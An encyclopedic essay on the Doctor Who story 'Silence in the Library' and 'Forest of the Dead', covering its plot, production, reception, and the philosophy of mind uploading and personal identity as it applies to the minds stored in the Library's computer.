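# The minds saved in CAL in Doctor Who's "Silence in the Library" and "Forest of the Dead"

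## The story and how it was made

"Silence in the Library" and "Forest of the Dead" are the eighth and ninth episodes of the fourth series of *Doctor Who*, the BBC's science fiction programme about a time traveller called the Doctor. Steven Moffat wrote the two-part story, Euros Lyn directed it, and BBC One broadcast it on 31 May and 7 June 2008. It takes place in the 51st century on the Library, a planet that holds every book ever written and has a computer at its core. A child's mind runs the computer, which has kept 4,022 visitors in storage for a hundred years.

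Outside fiction, transferring or copying a person's mind into a computer is usually called uploading. Researchers have proposed doing this through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it. Whether the result would still be the same person depends on one's theory of identity. According to the view called psychological continuity, a later person is you if your memories and character carry over in the right way. The characters barely use this vocabulary. One says she was "automatically uploaded", but nobody mentions whole brain emulation or psychological continuity. The episodes tell a horror story that includes a romance, and viewers have to learn how the storage works as the plot goes along.

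### "Silence in the Library"

*Silence in the Library*, TARDIS Guide's fan-made transcript of part one, opens with a therapy session. A girl in an ordinary present-day living room shuts her eyes and describes a vast library to her psychiatrist, Doctor Moon, while her father watches. She moves around the library by wishing and has always been alone there. Then the library's doors rattle and two strangers burst in.

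The strangers are the Doctor (David Tennant), an alien, and Donna Noble (Catherine Tate), the human who travels with him in his time machine, the TARDIS. He has come because somebody sent him a message asking him to, with a kiss at the end. They find nobody there, and the Doctor's scan detects no other humanoids, but it counts a million million living things of some other kind before it stops. A "courtesy node", a statue with the donated face of a dead person, plays them the head librarian's last warning, which is to run, and a second recording about counting the shadows.

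Six people in spacesuits blow open a door. Professor River Song (Alex Kingston), an archaeologist, leads the expedition, and Strackman Lux (Steve Pemberton), whose family built the Library, is paying for it. The others are Lux's assistant Miss Evangelista, whom the rest treat as a fool; Anita; Proper Dave, the pilot; and Other Dave. River greets the Doctor as someone she knows well and gets out a diary to work out which of their adventures he has already had. He has had none of them, because time travel has put their meetings out of order. She has known him for years, but he has never seen her before. She sent the message, and it reached him too early in his life.

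Nobody knows much about the disaster. A century ago the Library sent one message saying that the lights were going out, and then the computer sealed the planet. The message came with a scrap of data that read "Four thousand and twenty two saved. No survivors." River knows that exactly 4,022 people were in the Library that day. Lux's family needed three generations to decode the seals, and his expedition has not found any bodies yet.

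The girl is somehow connected to the Library. When Proper Dave tries to reach the data core, the storage at the centre of the planet, a telephone rings in her living room, but her father can't hear it. When the Doctor tries, his face replaces the cartoon on her television. She presses buttons on the remote control, and books fly off the shelves in the Library. Another button opens a panel in the Library wall. Miss Evangelista tries twice to tell the others about it, but they brush her off, so she goes through alone. They hear a scream and find a skeleton in rags.

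Miss Evangelista's voice continues after she dies. Each explorer's suit has a neural relay, a device that carries thoughts and can briefly hold a mind's pattern after death. The explorers call the fading pattern a data ghost. Miss Evangelista's ghost asks for Donna, the one person who was nice to her, then keeps repeating a sentence, then the words "ice cream", until River switches it off.

Her killers are the Vashta Nerada, swarms of microscopic flesh-eaters that look like shadows. The Doctor demonstrates by throwing a chicken leg into a shadow, and only the bone lands. Anyone they latch on to gains a second shadow, as Proper Dave does. The Doctor tries to teleport Donna to safety in the TARDIS, but she begins to appear there, screams and vanishes. The swarm kills Proper Dave inside his sealed suit, then walks the suit around while the relay repeats his last words.

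In the living room, Doctor Moon privately tells the girl that her real world is a lie, her nightmares are real, and there are people in the library whom only she can save. A little later, she announces that Donna Noble has been saved. Part one ends with the Doctor facing a courtesy node that has Donna's face and repeats the same sentence.

### "Forest of the Dead"

In part two, according to TARDIS Guide's *Forest of the Dead*, Donna is in a private hospital, where Doctor Moon says he has been treating her for two years. When he mentions the river, they are immediately there. She meets Lee McAvoy, a gentle man with a severe stammer, marries him and has two children, Joshua and Ella. Seven years pass in a few minutes of screen time. Donna is in the simulated world, a present-day town where the people missing from the Library now live.

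In the Library, the Doctor notices a signal interfering with his sonic screwdriver, the electronic tool he uses for nearly everything, and traces it to the moon. Lux explains that the moon is artificial. It is "a Doctor Moon", a virus checker that maintains and protects the main computer. River, who needs the Doctor to trust her quickly, whispers his real name in his ear, and he can think of only one reason why he would ever have told it to her.

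He then speaks to the swarm in Proper Dave's suit through the dead man's relay, and it answers. The Vashta Nerada hatch from spores in trees, and the Library's million million books were made from those trees. They hatched from the books rather than coming to the Library to hunt, and they regard the place as theirs. Other Dave, who has been urging the Doctor to leave, dies during the conversation.

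A woman in a black veil sends Donna a note that the world is wrong and meets her at a playground. The woman is what is left of Miss Evangelista, now brilliant and with a distorted face. She tells Donna to look properly at the children, who are all the same boy and girl, Joshua and Ella. The Doctor, outside that world, is working towards the same discovery. He realises that people who are out of danger are called "safe", not "saved". When the Vashta Nerada hatched, the computer teleported everyone off the floor but had nowhere to send them, so it saved them as it would a file.

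The girl, who has been watching on television, panics. She points the remote at her father and he vanishes, and a twenty-minute self-destruct countdown begins in the Library. She also makes Doctor Moon vanish, the one program that might have stopped the countdown. Donna's children disappear from their beds. Lux then reveals his family's secret, that CAL, the name on the computer's locked screens, is Charlotte Abigail Lux, his grandfather's youngest daughter. Her father put her mind into the computer when she was dying. She is the girl with the remote, and she has forgotten that she saved everyone.

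The Doctor plans to beam the stored people back out, which should also reset the computer. Charlotte lacks the memory for the transfer, so he will let her use his brain, which River says will kill him. He first bargains with the swarm, which by now has eaten Anita and is using her suit. He offers to leave it the Library in exchange for the people, and invites it to look him up. It gives him a day. River then knocks him out, handcuffs him to a pipe and wires herself in instead, because if he dies here she will never have met him. During the countdown she tells him about their last evening together, which is in her past and his future. He took her to see the Singing Towers of Darillium, wept, gave her his screwdriver and wouldn't explain.

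The visitors and Donna reappear. She finds no trace of a Lee among the people in the Library that day and decides she made him up. But Lee is standing on a teleport pad behind her. He sees her and starts to say her name, but he is teleported away before he can finish.

The Doctor leaves River's diary and screwdriver on a balcony and walks off, then runs back when he realises that his future self, who had years to think of a way to save her, must have given her the screwdriver for that purpose. It contains a neural relay that still holds her pattern. He plugs the screwdriver into the data core as its last light blinks, and River wakes in the simulated world, where Charlotte has brought her four dead colleagues to keep her company. In the final scene she closes her diary, says "Everybody lives", and kisses Charlotte goodnight. Critics have disagreed ever since about how happy the ending is.

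### Writing and production

TV Tropes' *Doctor Who S30 E8 "Silence in the Library"*, a fan wiki entry, traces an early version of the Library to Moffat's 1996 short story "Continuity Errors". He first planned the two-parter for the third series, with the Weeping Angels, statues that move when nobody is looking, as its monsters. He then withdrew from that slot, volunteered to write the episode that had to feature very little of the Doctor, and used the Angels in that episode, "Blink". For the fourth series he returned to the library, which he thought was a great setting for *Doctor Who* and not too exotic.

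Moffat created River Song to fix a plot hole. The archaeologists had to trust a man who had turned up inside a sealed planet, and the Doctor's "psychic paper", which passes for any credentials he likes, couldn't explain his presence. Moffat first decided that the Doctor should already know one of them, but he found this dull and decided that she should know the Doctor instead. Russell T Davies, the head writer at the time, described her as "sort of the Doctor's wife". The production team sought Kate Winslet for the part before casting Kingston, who learned only later that Moffat had always meant to bring the character back.

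Moffat had planned for Lee to be an overweight woman outside the simulated world, who had imagined herself as a man inside it. Viewers would have recognised her by the stammer. Davies said this was too big a concept for so brief a moment, and the idea was dropped during drafting. The stammer stayed in, and in the broadcast version it stops the couple finding each other. In 2020 Moffat revealed that he had also thought of Doctor Moon as a future incarnation of the Doctor, though nothing in the dialogue reflects this.

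The crew filmed in late January and early February 2008, with reshoots in March. They used Swansea's old central library as the main set and an electrical substation at a disused factory nearby as the computer core. Benjamin Cook, who visited for Radio Times' *Spine-chiller* (2008), watched Tennant on all fours tempting a shadow with a chicken leg, and heard Kingston admit that she had no idea what some of her lines meant. Both scripts leaked to *The Sun* before broadcast, according to io9's *New Secrets Of Doctor Who Season 4 Leak To Newspaper, BBC Outraged*. The BBC has since published them, and The Doctor Who Companion's *You Can Now Read 200+ Scripts for Doctor Who (and Spin-Offs) Online* (2024) lists all of series 4 among the scripts on the BBC Writers site.

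On 20 May 2008, eleven days before part one aired, the BBC announced that Moffat would succeed Davies as chief writer and executive producer (Weight 2008, *Steven Moffat to succeed Davies as Executive Producer*). According to TV Tropes, he wrote the story after this promotion. If that means after the announcement, it can't be right, because the reshoots were already over. In a blog post on From the Heart of Europe, *Silence in the Library / The Forest of the Dead*, Nicholas Whyte dates the writing to when Moffat was deciding whether to take the job. That fits better with an interview summarised on the day of broadcast (Weight 2008, *Moffat speaks to Big Issue Scotland*), in which Moffat said he had needed to think about the job and compared himself to Gordon Brown following Tony Blair.

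### Ratings, reviews and awards

Part one aired against the final of ITV's talent contest *Britain's Got Talent*. Its official audience was 6.27 million, while 11.52 million watched the contest, according to *Silence in the Library* (Marcus, 2008), a report for a *Doctor Who* news site. Marcus noted that this was the first time *Doctor Who* had lost its timeslot since returning in 2005. A week later, the audience rose to 7.84 million for part two, which ranked tenth among the week's programmes, according to Marcus's report *Forest of the Dead* (2008).

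Each part scored 89 on the Appreciation Index, Marcus reported, which equalled the programme's record. The index measures, out of 100, how much a selected panel of viewers enjoyed a programme, whatever the size of its audience. Marcus (2007), in *Utopia*, gave 77 as the average for drama on the two main channels and described anything above 85 as excellent. The talent show seems to have caused the weak audience for part one.

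Reviewers mostly agreed with the panel. Den of Geek's *Doctor Who series 4 episode 8 review* rated part one the best episode of the series so far by some distance, and *SFX* magazine gave it five out of five stars. Several critics singled out the data ghosts, which the *SFX* reviewer found "chilling and heartbreaking". Tate's performance in part two also received a lot of praise. Some critics had minor complaints. Travis Fickett of IGN scored part one 9.2 out of 10 but thought the Vashta Nerada were "a bit goofy" once they made skeletons walk. Ben Rawson-Jones of Digital Spy thought Moffat was repeating himself, and Keith Phipps of the A.V. Club found the second half less satisfying than the first.

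Whyte was less enthusiastic. He wrote in 2009 that the story cheated viewers by asking them to care deeply about River and the Doctor when she seemed unlikely to return on television. River went on to appear often while Moffat ran the show, and Whyte has since written in From the Heart of Europe that he was "completely wrong".

The two episodes were together a finalist for the 2009 Hugo Award for short-form dramatic presentation, one of science fiction's main prizes, but lost heavily to *Dr. Horrible's Sing-Along Blog*, a musical made for the internet. By Whyte's count, 2009 was the only year between 2006 and 2012 when *Doctor Who* did not win. The story won the 2009 Constellation Award for best script.

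The longest study of the story is Dale Smith's *Silence in the Library / The Forest of the Dead*, which Obverse Books published in 2024 in the Black Archive, a series of books on individual *Doctor Who* stories. (The second episode's title has no "The", as Tardis Wiki's article on the book points out.) Smith goes well beyond the two episodes to discuss Moffat's other television, and the last and longest of the five chapters is about how Moffat writes women. Others cover fear of the dark and fairy tale, River and time travel, and books and archives. The third chapter, "Nothing More Than Virtual Reality", is about simulation, death, and the philosophical and biological basis of identity.

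## How the computer saves people, and whether they survive

People get into the data core in three ways. Charlotte's father put her mind there while she was alive. The computer caught the visitors, and later Donna, in the middle of a teleport, and they are the only people who ever come out. Miss Evangelista and River arrived after their deaths, through neural relays that still held a pattern of their minds.

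| Who | What goes into the core | When | How accurate it is | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte | Her "living mind" | Shortly before she would have died | Nobody mentions errors | Nobody tries |
| The 4,022 visitors and Donna | The body as an "energy signature", and the mind | During a teleport, while alive | "Perfect", according to Miss Evangelista | Yes, even after a century |
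| Miss Evangelista and River | The pattern in a neural relay | After death | Badly damaged for Miss Evangelista, apparently complete for River | No, because the body is gone |

### Charlotte and the visitors

Lux gives the only account of how Charlotte entered the computer, and it's short. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of part two, he says that his grandfather put "her living mind inside" the Library, and he doesn't mention her brain. The Doctor calls her a child "hooked up to a mainframe", which sounds as if her brain might still be alive and wired to the machine. If so, she hasn't been uploaded and is instead a patient on elaborate life support. The episodes never clear this up.

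The visitors' case is clearer. They were stuck mid-teleport with nowhere to land, and the Doctor compares them to emails waiting to be sent. The computer then wrote them to its hard drive, which already held a backup of every book.

Moffat conceals what happened to the people in the Library by using "saved" in two senses. The Library's last message seems contradictory if "saved" means rescued, but he introduces the other meaning, stored, early on. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of part one, a courtesy node tells Donna that its face is one of many "saved to our extensive flesh banks", but she's too horrified by the dead man's face to think about the word. The Doctor works it out only in part two, prompted by Anita, who expects to die and promises that his secrets are "safe" with her.

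After the Doctor explains the difference, the characters go back to using the words loosely. Lux announces that 4,022 people are saved when they are physically standing in front of him. The Doctor tells Donna that he has "saved" River when he is about to put her on the hard drive, and Charlotte tells River that she's "safe" there. The other half of the message, "No survivors", is still ambiguous. It might only mean that nobody was left alive on the surface, but it could also mean that the people in the core don't count as survivors.

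Miss Evangelista, who understands the core better than anyone else in it, tells Donna that it stores her body as an energy signature and can make it real again at any time. Meanwhile, Donna's mind is running in the simulated world. Moffat doesn't say how the mind and the stored body connect, but the restored Donna looks for Lee and he recognises her, so their new brains must include memories from the simulation. If the computer had only restored a backup from when Donna stepped onto the teleport, she would never have heard of him.

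### Data ghosts

The explorers carry neural relays to send what the Doctor calls "thought mail". Data ghosts seem to be a side effect of the relays. The Doctor compares them to an afterimage, and River calls them a freak of technology. Miss Evangelista's ghost fades in a couple of minutes, but the ghost of Anita's grandfather lasted a day and kept talking about his shoelaces.

Miss Evangelista's ghost breaks down in stages. At first she can hold a conversation. She says she can't see, and begs Donna not to tell the others what she said earlier about being stupid. Donna promises, but the voice keeps repeating the request whatever she says, and River says the pattern is degrading. Then the voice says it can't think, stumbles over "I" and ends on "ice cream". Some people have heard this as "I scream", according to Tardis Wiki's *Miss Evangelista*, but the BBC's subtitles have "Ice cream". TARDIS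 Guide's transcript prints both, one turning into the other. Miss Evangelista did scream when the swarm took her, so Moffat may have wanted viewers to hear her memory of the scream decaying into nonsense.

The explorers disagree about what they're hearing. Proper Dave says she's just brain waves, and Donna objects that she's conscious and thinking. The Doctor compares her to a footprint on the beach with the tide coming in, which suggests that she has already gone, but he also tells Donna twice to help her.

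In the simulated world, Miss Evangelista explains that she was "a data ghost caught in the Wi-Fi" and that the upload was automatic. She blames transcription errors for her damaged face, and thinks a decimal point may have shifted in her IQ. She doesn't say when the upload happened, but it was probably before her pattern had worn down to "ice cream", because what was left by then couldn't have supplied her memories of the Library and Donna's kindness. If the core copied her while her relay was still running, there were briefly two Miss Evangelistas, and River switched one of them off. It's also unclear how a device that carries thoughts could pass on a face, or where the undamaged face she has at the end came from. According to Tardis Wiki, CAL restored it during the reboot.

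Proper Dave's ghost never holds a conversation. He first asks who turned out the lights while he's still alive. He then insists that he's fine and starts asking why he can't do something, and the lights on his communicator blink. After that he only repeats the question about the lights. The Doctor tells the swarm that this is a man's soul, trapped in the relay and going round forever. The Doctor is trying to shame the swarm, so he may be exaggerating, and "forever" certainly doesn't fit the grandfather whose ghost lasted a day.

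A voice from a relay doesn't prove that the wearer is still alive. Other Dave keeps telling the Doctor that they should go, and at some point he dies and his ghost goes on repeating the same words. The Doctor doesn't notice until he looks at him. Anita's voice still asks sensible questions about the escape plan after she has been dead for some time, because the swarm is thinking through her relay. The Doctor knows she is dead only because he has counted her shadows.

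The relay in River's screwdriver works much better. The screwdriver is lying just out of the handcuffed Doctor's reach when River joins the power cables, so the relay seems to pick up her mind from a distance. It keeps her pattern long enough for the visitors to reappear and start queuing to leave, though only one of its two lights is still working when the Doctor reaches the core. River wakes up lucid, with no visible errors. Moffat doesn't say why her copy is so much cleaner than Miss Evangelista's. The most likely reason is that the future Doctor had years to prepare the device, and the present Doctor plugs it straight into the core.

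The two Daves and Anita are harder to account for. They walk up to River looking perfectly healthy. Charlotte says only that she has brought some friends, and River doesn't ask her to explain. Perhaps the Wi-Fi caught their data ghosts, as it caught Miss Evangelista's. But her ghost could still talk and she came through deformed, while the last we hear from either Dave is one repeated sentence. A less comfortable possibility is that Charlotte made River's colleagues herself, since the simulated world also contains people who were never alive, such as Donna's children.

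### Is it still the same person?

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) begins his discussion of identity with a machine much like the Library's teleports. A scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The recording is sent by radio to Mars, where another machine builds the same body out of new matter, including a cut from that morning's shave. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button on Earth. Parfit asks whether the traveller has made a journey or died.

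He has died according to what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, under which you survive only as long as enough of your brain exists to be the brain of a living person. In other versions of this view, you survive as long as your body, or the living organism, does.

The Psychological Criterion defines psychological continuity more exactly. Parfit counts the direct connections between a person on one day and the next, such as memories of experiences, intentions that lead to actions, and beliefs and desires that persist. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from day to day. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so you can be the same person as a child whose days you've mostly forgotten.

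Continuity also needs the right kind of cause. The Narrow version of the criterion accepts only the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. The Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause. On the Wide and Widest versions, the man on Mars is the traveller.

Parfit's machine builds a living brain, so he doesn't have to ask whether a computer could be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers addresses that question in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He imagines artificial parts replacing a brain's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly the same job, so that the patient behaves normally throughout. It would be strange if consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced. If it faded slowly, the patient would be badly wrong about their own experience while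 insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely remains. The Doctor seems to agree, since he counts over four thousand "living minds" in the core, but Miss Evangelista calls the same people the dead of the Library.

A visitor who returns from the core easily passes the psychological test, at least if the cause doesn't have to be the normal one. Whether the visitor passes the physical test depends on what an energy signature is. If the teleport turns the visitors' own matter into energy and back, a lenient believer in the Physical Criterion might say they survived their century in the core, just as Parfit's gold watch is the same watch after a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. If the computer builds new bodies from a description, then by that criterion 4,022 people died a hundred years ago and replicas of them have walked out. Miss Evangelista calls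 Donna a "reproduction", which suggests that the computer makes replicas.

Philosophers disagree about cases like this. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about teletransportation with new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling it survival, and 31% accepted or leaned towards calling it death. Those with a psychological view of identity chose survival by 67% to 22%, and those with a biological view chose death by 70% to 12%.

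Miss Evangelista is harder to judge. She remembers the Library, is grateful to Donna, and acts on that gratitude, all connections of the kind Parfit counts. But the upload has drastically changed her intellect. Parfit says that on the Narrow version, character isn't continuous if someone tampers with the brain and causes radical, unwanted changes, so the woman in the veil would presumably be somebody new. On the Widest version, she could still be Miss Evangelista if enough of the rest of her psychology carried over. Her consciousness is also less certain, because Chalmers's argument depends on parts that work exactly like the originals.

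Parfit thinks that whether a person has survived can be an empty question, meaning that you could know everything that happened and still have no answer. He gives the example of a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule covers this, there's no answer to whether it's the same club. Miss Evangelista introduces herself as "what is left of Miss Evangelista", and it may be impossible to be more exact. Proper Dave's ghost is an easier case. Parfit says a single psychological connection isn't enough to make someone the same person, and the ghost's one repeated question is hardly more than that.

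River is dead on the Physical Criterion. She has a better case for survival on psychological grounds, since she wakes with her memories and her first reaction is fond exasperation with the Doctor. But a relay with one light left isn't obviously a reliable cause, so she may survive only on the Widest version of the Psychological Criterion. Chalmers thinks that whether uploading a preserved brain after death counts as survival depends on your view of uploading in general. He leans towards optimism, but says he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload him. He is much more confident that people would survive having their brains replaced gradually, but nobody in the Library is uploaded that way, except possibly Charlotte.

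In a paragraph that Nicholas Whyte quotes in From the Heart of Europe's *Silence in the Library / The Forest of the Dead, by Dale Smith*, from the identity chapter of Smith's 2024 book about the story, Smith assumes that the saved people survive. He compares the simulated world to Descartes' evil demon and the brain in a vat, and argues that nobody inside a simulation could prove it was one, because whoever runs it controls what they perceive. That doesn't quite fit this simulation, since Miss Evangelista proves to Donna that their world isn't real. Smith also calls the core a chance to cheat death. But whether someone's world is real is a separate question from whether that person is only a copy, and the core cheats death only if the person who wakes up in it is the same person who was saved.

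### Loading River twice

If the Doctor had copied River's pattern from the screwdriver and uploaded it to CAL twice, two women would wake up in white robes, both remembering Darillium. They can't both be River, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they clearly aren't, since one could be asleep while the other was reading to the children. Neither has a better claim to be River. So having River's pattern doesn't seem to be enough to make someone River, and it's hard to see why it would be enough if the Doctor uploaded it only once.

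The objection also applies to a single copy if the original still exists. In a variation of his story that Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He talks to his replica on Mars by two-way television. The replica promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish the book he's writing. The traveller finds this only slightly consoling, and he can't expect to wake up on Mars.

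Chalmers turns a similar case into an argument about uploading. If a computer copies Dave and leaves his body unharmed, the digital copy isn't Dave, so it isn't Dave when the copying destroys his body either. In the episodes, River dies, so she never meets her copy. If she had lived and the Doctor had plugged in the screwdriver anyway, she would surely have said that she was River and the woman in the core wasn't.

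One answer is to add a rule against branching. Both of Parfit's criteria say that identity holds only if the continuity hasn't branched, so the River in the core would be River only if there were one of her. Other philosophers say that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards, so a copy counts if the original has gone. Chalmers points out that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on something outside them. For example, River could stop being River because somebody plugged in a second screwdriver, even if she did nothing different.

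Parfit thinks we should care about psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, rather than identity. Both Rivers would have these, so on his view being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. Chalmers thinks that something like this, with Dave surviving as both the original and the copy, is the optimist's best reply. But it leaves open whether the copy has the same rights as the original, for example to Dave's possessions and friends.

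The philosopher Jonah Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, as a novel is something more than any one printed copy. A person could then have many instances, just as a book has many copies. This view would suit the Library, where the computer keeps the visitors on the same drive as the backup books. But it would conflict with the leading theories of identity, which Goldwater says treat a mind as one particular thing. He thinks Chalmers's argument fails for this reason.

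Moffat thinks the saved people are the real ones. In remarks that Andrew Pixley reported in 2008, he said the characters "sort of die" but end up "having a nice storyline". He doesn't believe in souls, and he said that for anyone who agrees, the saved people are "completely themselves, with nothing left behind", because the computer has copied all their memories.

This is a reasonable answer to viewers who think the copying must have missed something, if we set aside Miss Evangelista's errors. It doesn't answer the duplication objection, which doesn't depend on whether souls exist. If one screwdriver produced two Rivers, each would be completely herself in Moffat's sense, but there would still be two of them. Parfit illustrates the distinction with two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike without being the same ball. A soul would help Moffat here, because if River had one, it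 could go into one of the copies, and that copy would be her.

Moffat could borrow Parfit's answer that it doesn't matter whether the woman in the core is strictly River. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes the difficulty with this for people who hope to become posthuman. They believe uploading could work because they think a person is just a pattern, but they want it because they care about their own survival. According to Parfit, if a person is just a pattern, personal survival doesn't matter in that way. The Doctor is in a similar position. He runs because he thinks he's about to lose River. Parfit could give him just as much reason to run, but couldn't assure him that the woman who wakes up is River.

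## A computer run by a child's mind

The woman in the core, whoever she is, has woken up inside a computer run by another saved person, Charlotte. Charlotte controls the whole Library, but for most of the story she thinks she's an ordinary girl with a vivid imagination. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of part two, Lux calls her the "main command node" and says that in a way she is the computer.

Charlotte's commands go to the data core, and Doctor Moon maintains the system from orbit. She lives in a dream. When the Doctor reaches the core, the computer is in sleep mode and its readings suggest that it is dreaming. Lux says it's dreaming of a normal life and a lovely dad. Charlotte's real father built the Library, but the father in her living room is part of the dream. Whenever she mentions the Library, he tells her she has imagined it, which helps to hide the machine from her.

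### The living room and the Library

When Charlotte shuts her eyes, she seems to see through the Library's security cameras. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of part one, she opens her eyes at home and a camera in the Library switches off. When the Doctor prises it open with his screwdriver, she clutches her head at a noise her father can't hear, then falls onto a rug with the same stylised eye as the camera's lens cap. Her words, "No, stop it", scroll across a panel on the camera, and the Doctor apologises to it. A moment later she says others are coming, and a courtesy node repeats this to Donna as an official announcement.

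Anyone who tries to use the computer interrupts the girl at home, which is why her telephone rings. When the Doctor appears on her television, he mistakes her for a child on a crossed line and agrees to speak to her dad. Later, when he types on a keyboard in the core, her toys start to move.

Charlotte gives her own commands through the television remote, which has extra buttons under a cover. She tries them one after another without knowing what any of them do, so she sends the books flying and opens the panel by accident. Miss Evangelista would probably have stayed in the lit room with the others if Charlotte hadn't opened it.

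### Doctor Moon

Charlotte is a difficult patient for Doctor Moon because she needs the dream in order to be happy and the truth in order to run the Library. While her father is listening, Doctor Moon tells her that the Library is in her mind, which is true in a sense he doesn't explain. Once they're alone, he tells her that it's real.

Doctor Moon works to keep the truth from Donna. He asks whether she's still having dreams about the Doctor and the blue box, treating her memories of her real life as a symptom. When she asks how they got outside so quickly, he says they came down the stairs and passed Mrs Ali, "And then you remembered," and she does remember it. Later the Doctor's screwdriver blocks the signal from the moon, and for a moment Donna sees the Doctor standing where Doctor Moon was. Doctor Moon comes back, blames Mrs Angelo's rhubarb surprise, and tells Donna that she saw the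 Doctor and then forgot. She greets him as if he had just arrived and offers him tea.

Doctor Moon can apparently make people remember or forget something by telling them that they already have. He tries this with Charlotte to remind her that she saved everyone, but his reminders don't last, because he says she has forgotten "again".

Moffat's secret explanation for this character, that he is a future Doctor, came out in Doctor Who Magazine's *Steven, you know full well we're always winging it…* (2020), in which Moffat and Davies interviewed each other for an issue that went on sale in April 2020. Davies brought up an email from the time of production in which Moffat had described the last scene of *Doctor Who*. Bleeding Cool's *Doctor Who: That Time Steven Moffat Created Another Secret Doctor* quotes the email, in which the forty-fifth Doctor dies in River's arms on a battlefield and she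 goes off on adventures with his younger selves. She ends up in the data core, believing she'll never see him again, and then starts to wonder why anyone would call a moon "Doctor". In the interview, Moffat suggested that the Doctor had worried about her being lonely and put his dying mind inside the moon.

Moffat wrote that the idea of Doctor Moon being the Doctor was true only in his head, and it fits awkwardly with the episodes. Lux says "a Doctor Moon", as if it were a type of product. The idea would also mean that the Doctor himself convinced Donna, his old friend, that the Doctor was a delusion.

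### Donna's seven years

Donna experiences the cuts between scenes in the simulated world, though they look at first like ordinary television editing. She agrees to go fishing and is fishing in the next shot. Miss Evangelista explains that Donna received her note a few seconds ago, not last night, decided to come, and found herself arriving, because time there passes "in the manner of a dream".

Donna learns to fill the gaps herself. She tells Lee that she said she was tired, then they put the children to bed and watched television, and it becomes true as she says it. Near the end, when she's frightened, she gets the children through a whole bedtime by describing the warm milk, the cartoons and the story. She tells Doctor Moon that her seven years sometimes feel like seventy and sometimes like no time at all. "No time at all" is closer, since the seven years pass while the sun is setting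 on the Library. The computer wouldn't need to run her mind unusually fast, because she lives through only a few scenes and believes the rest happened.

The simulated world also reuses people. Miss Evangelista says that repeating Joshua and Ella all over the playground "saves an awful lot of space". Real computers save space in the same way, by storing one copy of a file and pointing to it wherever it's needed. Ella tells Donna that when Donna closes her eyes, "we just stop", much as a video game doesn't draw a room that no player can see.

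Repeating the children makes more sense if they have minds than if they're scenery, because scenery takes far less computation. In their 2008 technical report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, and that even a fairly simple working model of one human brain would take more than a thousand times as many. Miss Evangelista says that the children are fictions sustained only by Donna's belief, but they do ask their mother whether they're real.

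In From the Heart of Europe, Nicholas Whyte calls Donna's alternative history "rather moving". Moffat gives Donna very little time to become attached to this family, and Tate has to make viewers believe in seven years with them.

### How the computer fails

The Doctor finds an archive file that records a massive power surge at the start of the disaster, when all the teleports went off at once. Somebody had hit the alarm when the Vashta Nerada hatched. The computer had nowhere safe in the Library to put people down, and Moffat doesn't say why it couldn't send them to another planet. At the end of the story the visitors leave by teleport, but only three at a time. That rate may have been too slow for the original evacuation, since the swarm can strip a body within a few seconds.

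After storing the visitors, Charlotte had over four thousand minds "chatting away inside her head", as the Doctor puts it, and she forgot what she had done. The computer had sealed the planet, so nobody could come to help her. Doctor Moon could remind her, but she kept forgetting.

The Lux family knew what CAL was and told nobody. Lux's grandfather had asked only that Charlotte be left in peace, as "a secret, not a freak show". When the Doctor asks about CAL in part one, Lux refuses to answer because the Doctor hasn't signed his contract, and says he is protecting his family's pride. The Doctor has already spoken to Charlotte by then, and if Lux had told him who she was, he could have tried to reach her again while she was still calm. The Doctor finds out only when the Library has little more than ten minutes left.

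By then she has panicked. When Miss Evangelista starts telling Donna the truth, Charlotte shouts at the television that she mustn't. Some part of Charlotte must know there's a secret, even if she has forgotten what it is. She deletes her father when he asks what's wrong, then is horrified and throws the remote on the floor. The alarm sounds only after that, so it's unclear whether deleting him or throwing the remote started the countdown.

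Lux isn't worried at first, because Doctor Moon is programmed to protect CAL. But Doctor Moon can only talk to her, and she makes him vanish as well. The computer then announces that all Library systems are permanently offline.

The Library's design gave Charlotte control over Doctor Moon, who was supposed to look after her. He could protect her from a virus, but he couldn't overrule her when she was upset, and nobody else had the authority to step in.

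### The repair

Charlotte needs more memory to get people out of the computer, just as unpacking a large compressed file takes free disk space. A computer must write the unpacked version before it can delete the packed one.

If every mind takes up about the same space, River's brain adds only one four-thousandth of what the visitors already occupy. That could still be enough if the computer unpacks people one at a time and reuses the added space.

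It is less clear why lending the computer her memory kills River. She warns the Doctor that doing it himself would burn out both his hearts and that he wouldn't regenerate, which is how his species normally survives a fatal injury. This sounds more like electrocution than a brain running out of room, and she makes the connection by joining two power cables. He says he would have a chance and she has none, but she thinks neither of them would survive. She waits until the last second of the countdown, when she expects "a blip in the command flow" to improve the chances of a clean download, which leaves no time for a second attempt.

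It works. Doctor Moon is back at Charlotte's side in the simulated world afterwards, but her father doesn't reappear.

### How much space 4,022 people would need

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated how much storage a working model of one human brain would need. That depends on how much detail the model has to include, which nobody knew in 2008. In one of their middle estimates, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments and stores ten facts about the electrical state of each. At one byte per fact, that takes 10<sup>16</sup> bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. Storing 4,022 such models would take about 40 million terabytes.

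Hard drives that hold 30 terabytes are on sale today, so the visitors would fill about 1.3 million of them.

| Detail in the model | One brain (terabytes) | 4,022 brains (terabytes) | 30-terabyte drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and their connections | 8,000 | 32 million | 1.1 million |
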